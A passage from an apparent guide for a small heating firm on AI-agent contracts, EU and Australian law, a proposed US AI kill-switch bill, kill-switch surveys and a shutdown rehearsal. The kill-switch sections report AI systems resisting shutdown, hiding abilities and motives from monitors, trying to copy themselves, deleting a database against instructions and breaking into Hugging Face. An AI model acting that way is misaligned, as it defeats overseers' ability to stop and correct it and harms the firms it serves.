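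This comparison favours code because it assumes that a firm with its own code never has to move. Customers of the Assistants API wrote code but still had to move, because they kept their instructions and conversations on OpenAI's computers. A developer who keeps everything in their own code must still replace the model when the provider retires it, though that takes less work than replacing a whole product. The forum member who advised against switching to Gemini therefore went too far in arguing that OpenAI has nothing hosted left to withdraw from such a developer.

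If a programmer also had to spend 20 hours rebuilding a custom link to the booking system at each move, each move would cost $2,875, and the second would use up the whole saving. A builder therefore suits the heating firm as long as the email agent uses ready-made connections and the office keeps its own copies of the instructions, documents and test emails. If the agent needs a custom link, the firm should have a programmer write it as a separate server that follows the Model Context Protocol, so that the next builder can use it too.

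The product's age also matters. Agent Builder was still in beta, an unfinished early release, when Ramp and others praised how quickly they could build with it. A firm can judge building speed in an afternoon's trial, but that speed doesn't indicate how long the vendor will keep the product. For an agent that can pay refunds, the office manager would do better to wait until a new builder has been on sale for a year, or to try it first on a task she could go back to doing by hand.

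## What contracts and the law give the firm

In the examples so far, the heating firm has borne every cost itself, including mistaken refunds, manual work and replacing an agent. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard contracts, a small customer would rarely recover anything, even for a fault the vendor caused, and hardly ever more than a year's fees. European law gives a firm some rights over its data and some duties if it uses a risky agent, but little help in recovering a loss.

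### Two standard agreements

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern its API. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, dates them June 17, 2025. OpenAI's Services Agreement covers its API and ChatGPT Business, so the same contract applies to a script that calls OpenAI's models and to an agent made in OpenAI's builder.

The table uses the OpenAI agreement dated May 1, 2025. A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes the newer text on fee refunds, excluded losses and the right to leave after a cut in service, and the wording on those points hasn't changed. A firm should check the other points against the current agreement. Packaged agents come from many small vendors with different terms, so the last column lists what the heating firm should look for in its phone agent's contract.

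| | Anthropic, June 2025 | OpenAI, May 2025 | Look for in a phone agent's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime promise | None; the service comes "as available" | No percentage; the service must broadly match its documentation | A monthly percentage, and which plans get it |
| Credit for outages | None | None | The amount, and the deadline for claiming it |
| Grounds for suspension | Attacks, broken rules, legal bars, higher costs, a supplier's cut-off, unpaid fees | Broken rules, legal requirements, security emergencies, unpaid fees | Whether the vendor warns first, and where calls go |
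| Changes | New terms and prices after 30 days | New prices after 14 days; a right to leave if an update materially reduces the service | Notice of a new model, price or feature |
| How the vendor can end the contract | 30 days' notice, without a reason | 30 days' notice of non-renewal, or after an uncorrected breach | At least 60 days' notice |
| Data afterwards | Access ends; Anthropic destroys data on request | OpenAI deletes data within 30 days | An export period and a usable format |
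| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event | The amount and the exceptions |
| Who answers for the agent's work | The customer must check that outputs suit its purpose | The customer is "solely responsible" for its use of outputs | Any responsibility the vendor accepts for wrong prices or bookings |

The "Service Credits" in OpenAI's agreement are a prepaid balance for usage and are unrelated to outages.

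### Suspension, changes and closure

Anthropic can suspend a customer for a breach by "any User", which covers the customers of a company that builds products on Claude. Suppose the phone agent's vendor serves 400 firms through one Anthropic account and one of them uses the agent for fraud. Anthropic could suspend the vendor, and the heating firm's phone agent would stop too.

Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension, so the vendor would have to bear its own loss and has little reason to promise its customers compensation. The call diversion code on the front of the office folder would help the heating firm more than any clause in the vendor's contract.

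OpenAI can suspend a customer on fewer grounds. If one employee's account causes the problem, OpenAI may ask the firm to suspend that account, and suspend it itself only if the firm is slow to do so. It promises reasonable efforts to warn a customer before suspending the whole service, but may act without warning where necessary. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice but doesn't say it will give that notice before the suspension.

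For a twelve-person firm, an expired payment card is probably more likely to lead to suspension than an attack or fraud. Both companies may cut off customers who haven't paid. The office manager should put the card's expiry date in the calendar and have billing messages sent to an address that two people read.

OpenAI emails that account address if an update materially reduces what its service can do, and the customer then has five business days to give 30 days' notice of leaving. If the email goes to the consultant who set up the account, and the consultant is on holiday, the firm can miss the deadline and lose this right. The right doesn't apply to beta features.

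The contracts can end on much shorter notice than the providers publish for retiring a model. Anthropic can end the whole agreement on 30 days' notice, half the minimum it gives before retiring a model and well short of the 12 weeks the office manager would need to replace the email agent. OpenAI cannot end the contract midway without a reason, but it can decline to renew on 30 days' notice, so its wording gives a firm on a monthly plan little extra security.

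Neither contract gives the firm time to export its data after the contract ends. OpenAI must delete the customer's content within 30 days but could do so on the first day, so the firm needs to finish its export before it cancels.

### A claim for $3,800

Suppose the heating firm pays a vendor $100 a month for the tool used to build its email agent. A fault on the vendor's side causes a night of wrong refunds, and the firm loses $3,800, as in the earlier example of a slow stop.

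Under either standard agreement, the firm would get no credit. Large cloud companies do publish uptime agreements for many services, usually with a credit against a later bill. Suppose the firm's plan promised 99.9% uptime each month, which allows 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and credited 10% of the fee for any month that fell short. The email agent paid out so much money because it was working all night. The vendor met its uptime promise and would owe nothing. If there had also been a three-hour outage that month, the credit would be $10 on a $100 fee.

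| Route | Most the firm gets back | Least it still loses |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime credit, with no outage that month | $0 | $3,800 |
| A 10% credit, if there was also a long outage | $10 | $3,790 |
| Damages, after 12 months as a customer | $1,200 | $2,600 |
| Damages, after three months as a customer | $300 | $3,500 |

To get damages, the firm has to show that the vendor broke a promise, and whether it can do so depends on what went wrong. If the model misread the refund rule, the firm will probably get nothing, because both agreements make customers responsible for checking outputs and Anthropic expressly declines to promise that they are accurate.

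The firm has a better case if one of the product's controls failed, for example if the office manager had required approval for refunds over $100 and the builder didn't enforce that setting. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, so a documented approval step that doesn't work could be a breach. She would need to show what the setting was that night, using the settings and run history she saved after the stop.

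The vendor could still argue that the refunds were an indirect loss, which both agreements exclude. Refunds paid by mistake look like a more direct loss than missed bookings, but an arbitrator might disagree. OpenAI's cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms don't list that exception, though they limit liability only as far as the law permits. If the faulty feature was in beta, OpenAI accepts no liability for it.

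Pursuing the claim could cost more than it returns. Anthropic's customers must first spend 45 days trying to settle a dispute informally, and OpenAI's must spend 60. Both companies then require arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. Anthropic's arbitration takes place in San Francisco for American customers and in Dublin for those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A lawyer charging $300 an hour would use up the $1,200 in four hours. The owner would do better to send the vendor a short letter with the evidence and ask for a goodwill credit, which might take an hour.

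The firm should also ask its insurer, in writing, whether its policy covers money that an AI agent pays out by mistake, because a policy written for burglary and faulty repairs may not.

### Answering to customers

People harmed by the agent's mistakes will seek redress from the heating firm, whatever the firm has agreed with a vendor. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$800 after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims decision in one Canadian province doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but an American firm would be unwise to count on a different ruling.

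A customer of the firm could also bring a claim against the model provider. Under OpenAI's terms, the firm agrees to cover OpenAI's damages and reasonable legal fees if the claim relates to an application the firm built or to content from its account. The 12-month cap doesn't limit this obligation. Anthropic requires a narrower promise, covering only claims about data the firm supplied or about use that broke Anthropic's rules, but it is also uncapped.

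In return, both providers make one uncapped promise, to defend customers against claims that the service infringes somebody's intellectual property, subject to exceptions. This could be important to a design studio, but a heating firm that sends emails about boilers is unlikely to need it.

### What a small buyer can change

A firm that spends $100 a month can't realistically negotiate a higher liability cap with a model provider, but it can choose how much to commit in advance. OpenAI doesn't refund fees except where the law or the agreement requires it, and customers normally can't cancel a minimum-spend commitment. If an annual plan costs $1,000 instead of $1,200 in monthly payments, the firm saves $200 but could lose up to $1,000 if the product becomes useless in the second month. For a new product, paying monthly is worth the extra cost.

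Small vendors have more reason to bargain. The company behind the phone agent may have a few hundred customers and may care about losing one. The owner could reasonably ask it for:

- 60 days' written notice before it closes the product or changes the model
- a transcript export in an ordinary file format, for 30 days after the contract ends
- a refund of unused prepaid fees if it closes the product
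- written confirmation that the phone number belongs to the firm

The answers need to go into the contract or a signed addition to it. Anthropic's terms, for example, replace all other understandings, and both sides must sign any change except Anthropic's own updates. A customer can't later rely on a salesperson's assurance on a call that "we're never down."

A more expensive plan may come with an uptime promise, better records or faster support. The heating firm should price each of these separately. If the next plan up costs $300 more a month, the firm would pay an extra $3,600 a year, nearly as much as it lost on the bad night. A spending cap in the payment service would have limited that loss for almost nothing. Better controls are a stronger reason to upgrade than credits, which would come to $40 a month on a $400 plan at the same 10% rate.

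The firm could also buy the model through a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and would then get that company's contract and support, and perhaps an uptime agreement. It should check that the agreement covers the particular model service and customers who pay by usage. The agreement wouldn't cover the firm's own script, its mailbox or a builder bought from another company.

OpenAI's agreement allows customers to buy its services through a reseller, but it sets the liability cap at the amount the customer "paid to OpenAI" in the previous year. Read literally, the cap could be zero if the customer paid only the reseller. An arbitrator might read it less strictly. A buyer can also ask the reseller to state in writing what its own liability would be.

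### Stopping an agent under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems largely according to their use. It applies to firms established in the EU and to some outside it, including those whose agents produce output used there. A heating firm in Ohio with only local customers would have no duties under the Act, but the same firm in Dublin would have some.

The strictest rules that matter to an ordinary business cover "high-risk" systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it properly. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

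Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use, even during a busy week, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

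The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, managing workers, credit decisions and access to education. None of the heating firm's current agents appears to have a use on the list, but some agents it might plausibly add would.

| Agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phone agent that books visits | Probably not | Ordinary customer service |
| Email agent that pays refunds | Probably not | Handling money isn't on the list by itself |
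| Quote script | Probably not | It drafts prices for staff to check |
| Agent that ranks job applicants | Yes | Recruitment |
| Agent that assigns jobs by each engineer's past performance | Yes | Allocating work on the basis of individual behaviour |
| Agent that decides which customers can pay for a boiler in instalments | Yes, if it judges their creditworthiness | Access to credit |

Small differences in design can change how the Act treats an agent. An agent that sends the nearest free engineer to each job is probably outside the list, because location and availability aren't behaviour or personal traits. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task within a listed use, such as putting applications in date order. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people.

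Agent builders make it easy for a firm to become an AI system's provider, as well as its deployer, by accident. This could happen if the office manager used a general-purpose builder to make an agent that ranks applicants for the next reception job. The firm would then have to manage risks, write technical documentation and design the human oversight itself. For a twelve-person firm that hires once a year, that would be far more work than the few hours of reading the agent would save.

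The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses on the list, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. A firm that buys a recruitment agent now should still ask how the vendor plans to comply, since the firm may be using the agent when the rules take effect.

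One duty already applies to ordinary agents. Since August 2, 2026, providers of AI systems that deal directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it's obvious. For the phone agent, this duty falls on the vendor. The heating firm may count as the provider of the email agent, because it assembled the agent and runs it under its own name. A line at the bottom of each email disclosing the use of AI would be an easy precaution.

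The Act doesn't provide for a refund of the $3,800, and it doesn't require an off switch for most office agents. The owner of an ordinary email agent has to rely on the product, the agent's credentials or the contract for a way to stop it.

### Leaving a vendor under the EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act (2023) gives customers more practical help when they want to move. Its rules on switching between cloud services have applied since September 12, 2025. A vendor must put them in its contract, and they work in this order:

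1. The customer gives notice that it wants to switch. The contract can't require more than two months.
2. A transition period of up to 30 days follows, in which the vendor must help with the move and keep the service running. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the vendor can extend the period to at most seven months, but must explain why.
3. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.
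4. The vendor erases the data.

On the standard timetable, the heating firm would have about four months between giving notice and the erasure. That is longer than the 12 weeks the office manager needs to replace the email agent, and much better than what the firm would get under a contract that ends access immediately.

Until January 12, 2027, a vendor can charge for switching no more than the switch directly costs the vendor. After that, it can't charge for switching at all. The ban doesn't cover ordinary subscription fees or a penalty for leaving a fixed-term contract early. A firm that signed for three years could therefore move its data for free and still owe money for the remaining months.

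The Act covers "data processing services", which give customers on-demand network access to shared, scalable computing resources. Its introduction makes clear that software sold as an online service can qualify. The Act doesn't mention agent builders, but a builder that runs customers' agents on its own computers probably qualifies. A packaged phone agent may qualify too, although its vendor could argue that it sells call answering and the computers are incidental.

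If the Act applies, the firm can take the data it put in and the data its use produced. For the email agent, this should include the instructions, the price list and the message history. The vendor can withhold its trade secrets and intellectual property, so the firm has no claim to the model or the builder's software. If no agreed standard exists, the export must come in a common machine-readable format. Even with the export, another builder may not be able to run the agent.

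Two exemptions from the switching rules matter to small firms. The rules don't apply to test versions offered for a limited time, so they may not cover some beta products. A firm can put a lot into such a product, as with Agent Builder, which OpenAI closed while it was still in beta. Services made largely to order for one customer are exempt from the ban on switching charges and from some technical duties, but not from the rules on notice and data retrieval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for some older contracts, including those of smaller vendors.

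The switching rules are much less useful when the vendor closes the product or goes out of business. They don't require a vendor to keep a product running, and a right to 30 days of data retrieval is of little use if the vendor is insolvent and has stopped paying for its servers. A nightly export leaves the firm with a recent copy of its data in either case.

The Act also covers unfair data terms that one business imposes on another. A clause is presumed unfair if it prevents the weaker business from getting a copy of its own data during the contract or within a reasonable time afterwards. The vendor then has to justify the clause, and an unfair clause isn't binding. The rules also cover terms on liability for breaking data obligations, but not a general cap on what a vendor pays for a bad refund.

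### Small business contracts in Australia

Australia's protections for small firms cover more of the contract. Its consumer law also applies to standard contracts with businesses that have fewer than 100 employees or less than A$10 million in annual turnover. A term is unfair if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties, would harm one of them if applied, and isn't reasonably necessary to protect the other's legitimate interests. An unfair term is void, and since November 2023 courts have been able to fine companies for using one.

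An Australian heating firm could therefore challenge a vendor's liability cap, or its power to change the contract whenever it likes, without showing that the term concerned data. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's caps also protect the customer, and a company charging $100 a month has a legitimate reason to limit what it might have to pay. Anthropic's terms also specify California law and a San Francisco arbitrator for Australian customers, so the firm might first have to argue about which country's rules apply. The law is probably more useful against a local phone-agent vendor, which may change a clause when a customer points out the risk of a fine.

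### The AI Kill Switch Act

American law has no general counterpart to the EU's rules on overseeing high-risk systems or switching cloud services. A bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would instead let the government order a provider to use an off switch. The Secretary of Homeland Security would hold this power, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

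The bill applies to a company that offers its AI system to others if the system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earned the company and its affiliates at least $500 million in the previous year. A company can qualify even if it built its product on somebody else's model, so the bill could cover a very large agent vendor. It would not cover the heating firm or the small company behind its phone agent. The department would update these definitions every year and would have to consider the burden on small businesses.

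Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary could order any of these, in proportion to the danger, after finding that one of the following had happened outside testing:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
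- It did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The company would have to obey the order as soon as practicable and, where practicable, tell users how it affects them. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would then have five days to decide. If the Secretary didn't answer in that time, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force in the meantime, so a company that used its full 48 hours could wait a week for an answer. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

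Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to introduce the bill again.

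On September 16, Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass a separate bill, his AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, which a single objection can prevent. Senator Rand Paul objected (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*).

### Arguments over a government off switch

Supporters of a bill to require a kill switch say no law now requires the makers of the most powerful models to be able to intervene when one behaves dangerously. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters favoured a guaranteed shutdown capability, but it is easy to say yes to a guaranteed off switch when the question doesn't mention what else would stop working.

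A stronger argument is that the government has already shut down models without a law designed for the purpose. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. The bill instead offers defined triggers, milder options than a full shutdown, a report to Congress and notice to users. A firm that depends on a model has reason to prefer this process because it can read the rules in advance.

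Paul objected to the Senate bill because Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understands the technology, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the House bill, argues that developers who can stop their agents will release products faster and win more customers. Neither offers figures. Keeping an off switch would probably cost little for a company with $500 million in revenue from one system, so the effect on innovation would depend mainly on how often the government used its power.

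One of the bill's four triggers has a high threshold of ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but the other three don't require any harm. Read literally, the term "loss-of-control scenario" could include an agent that broke its instructions and deleted one company's database, as happened at PocketOS. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so a national shutdown over such a case is unlikely. Still, the department's decisions would be easier to predict if the bill set a minimum level of harm for all four triggers.

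The bill may not cover the incident that prompted it. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill applies to incidents outside testing and to systems that a company offers to others. Lieu's office nevertheless says the bill addresses the problem.

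A shutdown order might also fail against the systems that most need to be shut down. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable off switches. This is a good reason to test the switch before an emergency. The bill would have the department audit compliance after an order, but it doesn't expressly require regular drills beforehand.

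### What a shutdown order would mean for a small firm

For the heating firm, an order against its model provider would look like an outage with no announced end. The firm would get no advance warning, and the bill gives users no right to appeal and no compensation. Under their contracts, OpenAI may suspend service when the law requires it, and Anthropic accepts no liability for a suspension on legal grounds. If the order lasted a week, the office would have 840 emails to answer by hand.

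When the department writes the rules, it would have to consider the gentler option of moving work that depends on a model to a backup system or an earlier version. That could spare most customers, provided the earlier version doesn't have the same fault. If an agent's settings name the newer model, somebody would still have to change them and test the agent, unless the provider redirected its requests.

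*First Take*, from the research and advisory company Gartner, warns that an agent written directly for one vendor's API would break immediately. It urges large companies to build systems that can swap one model for another. Gartner sees a "high probability" of disruption to outside models but doesn't estimate how often the government would cause it. For the quote script, switching providers automatically saved only about $60 a year against ordinary outages, and a rare government order would add little to that saving. A spare copy of the email agent on another company's model costs little and would cover both shutdowns and outages.

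An open-weight model on the firm's own computer would probably keep running, because the order would bind the company that offers the hosted service, which can't switch off copies that customers have downloaded. This also limits what the government could achieve with the power. The owner should ask whether the phone agent's backup model comes from a different provider, since the same order might cover a backup from the same company.

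## Survey evidence and how a firm can test itself

A contract or a law may give a firm the right to stop an agent, but neither shows how long stopping it would take. Several recent surveys cover this question, but none reports results for a firm of twelve people. The heating firm can learn more by spending a morning stopping and restoring its own agents.

### What the surveys asked

ISACA, a professional body for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled 681 professionals in Europe in February 2026. Worldwide, the same poll covered more than 3,400 people (ISACA, 2026).

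Companies that sell related products paid for the other surveys. Kiteworks, which makes data security software, ran one survey for its *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025) and another for *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2026). Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, produced the *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). Token Security, which sells tools for controlling agents' access, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) and helped write the questions.

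| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA, Europe | 681 audit, security and privacy staff | How quickly could your organisation halt an AI system in a security incident? | 59% did not know, 21% said within half an hour |
| ISACA, worldwide | Over 3,400 people in similar jobs | The same | 56% did not know, 32% said within an hour, 7% said longer |
| Kiteworks, late 2025 | 225 security, IT and risk leaders, 97% from organisations with at least 1,000 employees | Is a kill switch in place? | 60% had none |
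| Kiteworks, spring 2026 | 459 people in similar jobs | The same | 30% had one |
| Wolters Kluwer, April 2026 | 230 US bankers | In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared? | 38% chose regulatory reporting, 34% chose kill-switch protocols |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | How do you retire agents? | 21% had a formal process, 19% were highly confident that they fully retire agents |

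### Not knowing and not being able

ISACA's European poll doesn't show how many organisations could stop a faulty AI system within half an hour, because 59% of respondents gave no time. The share could be anywhere from 21%, if none of those respondents' organisations could do it, to 80%, if all of them could. Even the 21% who said they could were estimating. The figures are therefore too uncertain to support ISACA's suggestion that a faulty system could run unchecked for more than half an hour at most organisations.

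Many of the respondents work in audit or privacy, so they may not know how long a shutdown takes, even if a colleague could do it quickly. Of the respondents worldwide who named a time, about four in five said an hour or less.

If nobody knows who has access, somebody has to find out while the agent carries on working. Two other answers from the worldwide poll are more worrying. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals* (2026), 39% did not know whether a documented process existed. If the people who audit a system don't know whether it has a shutdown procedure, the staff working at night probably don't know either.

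### The 72% headline

The figure in American Banker's headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* comes from a Wolters Kluwer survey that asked bankers to pick the one area of incident response in which their institution was least prepared. It is the sum of the 34% who picked kill-switch protocols and the 38% who picked reporting AI failures to regulators. The other choices were putting things right for customers and preparing for deliberate attacks.

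The answers show what bankers worry about most, but not how many banks lack a kill switch. The four shares would add up to 100% even if every bank were well prepared. A banker whose bank had a tested switch could still choose it as the weakest of four strong areas, and one whose bank had no switch could choose regulatory reporting because that was in a worse state.

American Banker gives the actual survey question in the body of its article. Wolters Kluwer (2026) made a similar mistake in its own press release, which reports that 34% of respondents said kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". Corporate Compliance Insights' *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off Bank AI* correctly describes the finding as the two areas where respondents felt least prepared.

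### What counts as a kill switch

Kiteworks asked more directly, but its 60% figure also needs careful reading. Kiteworks describes organisations without a kill switch as unable to terminate a misbehaving agent quickly, which is a stronger claim. Its second report explains that only a formal, documented ability to terminate agents on demand counts as a kill switch. By that definition, an office manager who could revoke an agent's access in two minutes, but had never written down how, would have no kill switch.

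Some of the organisations may have had no AI to stop, since only 64% of those in the second survey had AI in production. If only organisations with AI in production had a kill switch, 47% of them had one, compared with 30% of the whole sample.

Kiteworks concludes that the situation worsened between its two surveys, with the share lacking a kill switch rising from 60% to 79%. But the same report elsewhere gives the second figure as 70%, which would make the rise only ten points. The two versions of the second figure differ by nine points, nearly as much as that rise, so the trend is doubtful.

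Its questions about practice are more useful to a small firm. Among organisations with AI in production, 23% had never tested whether they could terminate an agent. In the previous year, 22% of organisations using AI had revised, rolled back or restricted at least one deployment because of data security worries. At that rate, a firm would need its rollback procedure about once every five years for this reason alone.

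Retiring an agent that nobody needs any more is a slower kind of stop. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) calls the risk from unused agents that keep their credentials "retirement debt". In its survey, 82% of organisations had found an agent in the past year that they hadn't known about, and a firm can't stop an agent it doesn't know exists. When an agent exceeded its scope, only 11% blocked the action automatically.

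### Where small firms fit

No public survey seems to have asked small firms how quickly they can stop an agent. Wolters Kluwer's respondents included people at community banks with less than $1 billion in assets, but the company doesn't report their answers separately. ISACA's published results aren't broken down by firm size either.

Kiteworks's second report gives separate results for small organisations, which it defines as those with fewer than 1,000 employees. They reached its top group for security and AI governance at about one and a half times the average rate, but that works out at only three of the nine that took part, and Kiteworks itself advises caution.

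Surveys of genuinely small firms tend to ask about adoption. TechInformed's *SMBs test AI agents before ROI is proven, Upwork finds* covers one such survey. The web hosting company Bluehost found that 79% of small business owners had heard of AI agents and 16% had deployed one. The low deployment rate may be why nobody has published figures on stopping agents, since a survey of 500 owners would reach only about 80 who had deployed one.

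Figures on ordinary computer security are a rough substitute for figures on agents, because a firm with no plan for a hacked mailbox probably has none for a misbehaving agent. Data Centre Solutions' *Cyber security climbs the SMB agenda as AI pressure exposes resilience gaps* reports that 13% of micro businesses and 21% of small ones called their approach to security proactive, compared with 48% of medium-sized firms. Only 36% of the businesses surveyed tested their incident response plans. In Britain, 25% of businesses have a formal incident response plan, according to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*, which reports on DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*.

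Small firms do have some advantages. The heating firm's owner can decide to stop an agent without calling a meeting, and the office manager who spots wrong refunds in the ledger can pause the agent that paid them. She has only three agents to keep track of, although she should ask whether any of the engineers have set up others.

Small firms' main weakness is how few people have administrator access. Suppose an administrator is out of reach for a quarter of the hours in a week. With one administrator, a fault has a 25% chance of starting when nobody can be reached. With two whose absences are unrelated, that chance falls to 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. But two people in the same office sleep at the same hours and take the same public holidays, while the email agent runs all night, so the real figure is higher.

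Small firms also have less influence over vendors. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer told American Banker that banks need to press their vendors to provide kill switches. A small firm paying a vendor $100 a month can hardly do the same.

The heating firm is therefore probably faster than a bank at stopping an agent on a Tuesday morning but slower on a Saturday night, and it can find out by timing itself.

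### Planning the rehearsal

Continuity planners distinguish between a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through what they would do, and a functional exercise, in which they do it. A tabletop exercise is a good way to start, but people won't find out that a password has expired by talking. The heating firm should run a functional exercise on a weekday in a quiet month.

Before the day, the owner should write a card on how to stop an agent. Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a rehearsed plan should settle who has the authority to stop the AI, what triggers a stop, what the fallback is, and who tells the regulator and the customers. The heating firm has no regulator to tell about a wrong refund, so its card could be brief. Under it, the owner, the office manager and the assistant may each stop any agent without asking, and two refunds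 that nobody can explain are reason enough. Staff then work from the paper folder, and the office manager writes to any customers affected.

A rehearsal can cause damage. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, warned in the same article that taking an AI system offline mid-task without a fallback is itself an incident. The day before the rehearsal, the office manager should turn on approval for every refund, so that the agent can't pay anyone without approval if the stop fails. She should also check what else uses the agent's credentials and create a made-up customer for the tests. If a caller reports a gas smell or the phone queue grows too long to manage, the owner ends the exercise.

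The morning could run like this:

| Start | Activity | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | Read the card and agree the rules | 15 |
| 8:45 | The deputy stops the email agent, then the other two | 30 |
| 9:15 | The office works by hand | 60 |
| 10:15 | Restore a saved version and test it | 75 |
| 11:30 | Recover deleted test records | 20 |
| 11:50 | Open exports outside the products | 20 |
| 12:10 | Enter the paper log and restart the email agent | 20 |

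The firm can turn the phone agent back on after the hour of manual work. The email agent stays off until it has passed its tests, which leaves fewer than 20 messages to answer by hand or hold back. Somebody should check the mailbox every hour for urgent ones.

### What to time and what counts as a pass

A firm should base its pass marks on limits it has already set. If its phones can be out for at most 15 minutes, it fails the test if diverting calls takes 20. It should time each test until work is back to normal, including checks and clearing the backlog, as in Defend ND's guide.

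| Exercise | What to time | Pass | Likely failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deputy stops an agent | From the order to the last control used | 15 minutes for email, 5 for the phone, 60 for quotes, and no action afterwards | No permission, a login code sent to the absent person, a forgotten schedule |
| Staff work by hand | How long each caller waits | Every caller reaches a person within 15 minutes, every email gets an answer, and unfinished quotes are in the log | Old price list, missing diversion code, bookings left on paper |
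| Staff restore a saved version | From opening the folder to the last test | 75 minutes, every money and safety case right, at least 28 of 30 right overall | Missing settings, a retired model |
| Staff recover a test record | From deletion to return, and the age of the copy | 20 minutes, a copy within the data-loss limit, later changes intact | Only the vendor can restore it, or the restore overwrites newer work |
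| Staff open an export | From the request to finding one customer's history | 20 minutes, on a computer with no login to the product | A format nothing else reads, links that need an account |

For the first exercise, the office manager plays the absent administrator. She puts her phone in a drawer and may not help. The assistant has the folder and her own login, and the owner times the exercise. At five messages an hour and up to $200 for each, every 15 minutes of delay could cost the firm up to $250, about the most the owner wants to risk.

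The first problem to look for is a login code that the deputy can't receive. Many products send a code to the administrator's phone when somebody signs in from a new computer. If the office manager is the administrator, a deputy who borrows her password still can't sign in without the code. A written procedure won't reveal this problem unless somebody follows it while she is out of reach.

The assistant should finish by sending the test email from a private address. The firm can then also use the hour of manual work to check that nothing is still acting.

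The office manager rejoins for that hour. At the usual rate, there will be five or six calls, five emails and two quotes to handle, which is about 75 minutes of work. The two of them have about 60 minutes to spare between them, so a quote will probably have to wait. One hour is a small sample, so anywhere from two to ten calls would be normal. If the morning is slow, an engineer can phone from his van and pretend to be an awkward customer.

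The firm should restore the version saved on its own drive. To test record recovery, the office manager changes one test record, deletes another, and then restores the deleted one. If the restore also undoes her change to the first record, it would wipe out real work too. The export is best tested on a laptop that has never logged in to the product, because an office computer may open the file only by signing in in the background.

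### An illustrative score sheet

These results are invented, but each failure is one that a firm of this size could easily have.

| | Email agent | Phone agent | Quote script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy stops it | 22 minutes, code went to the office manager's phone: fail | 4 minutes, by ending call forwarding: pass | 3 minutes, by revoking its key: pass |
| Work by hand | 5 of 5 emails answered: pass | 6 of 7 callers reached a person in time: fail | 1 of 2 quotes written, the other logged: pass |
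| Restore a saved version | 70 minutes, 29 of 30 cases right: pass | Firm's own settings re-entered in 5 minutes: pass for settings only | Saved copy names a retired model: fail |
| Recover a test record | Job note back in 9 minutes: pass | Booking back in 3 minutes, from a copy 11 hours old: fail | Price back in 6 minutes, later change kept: pass |
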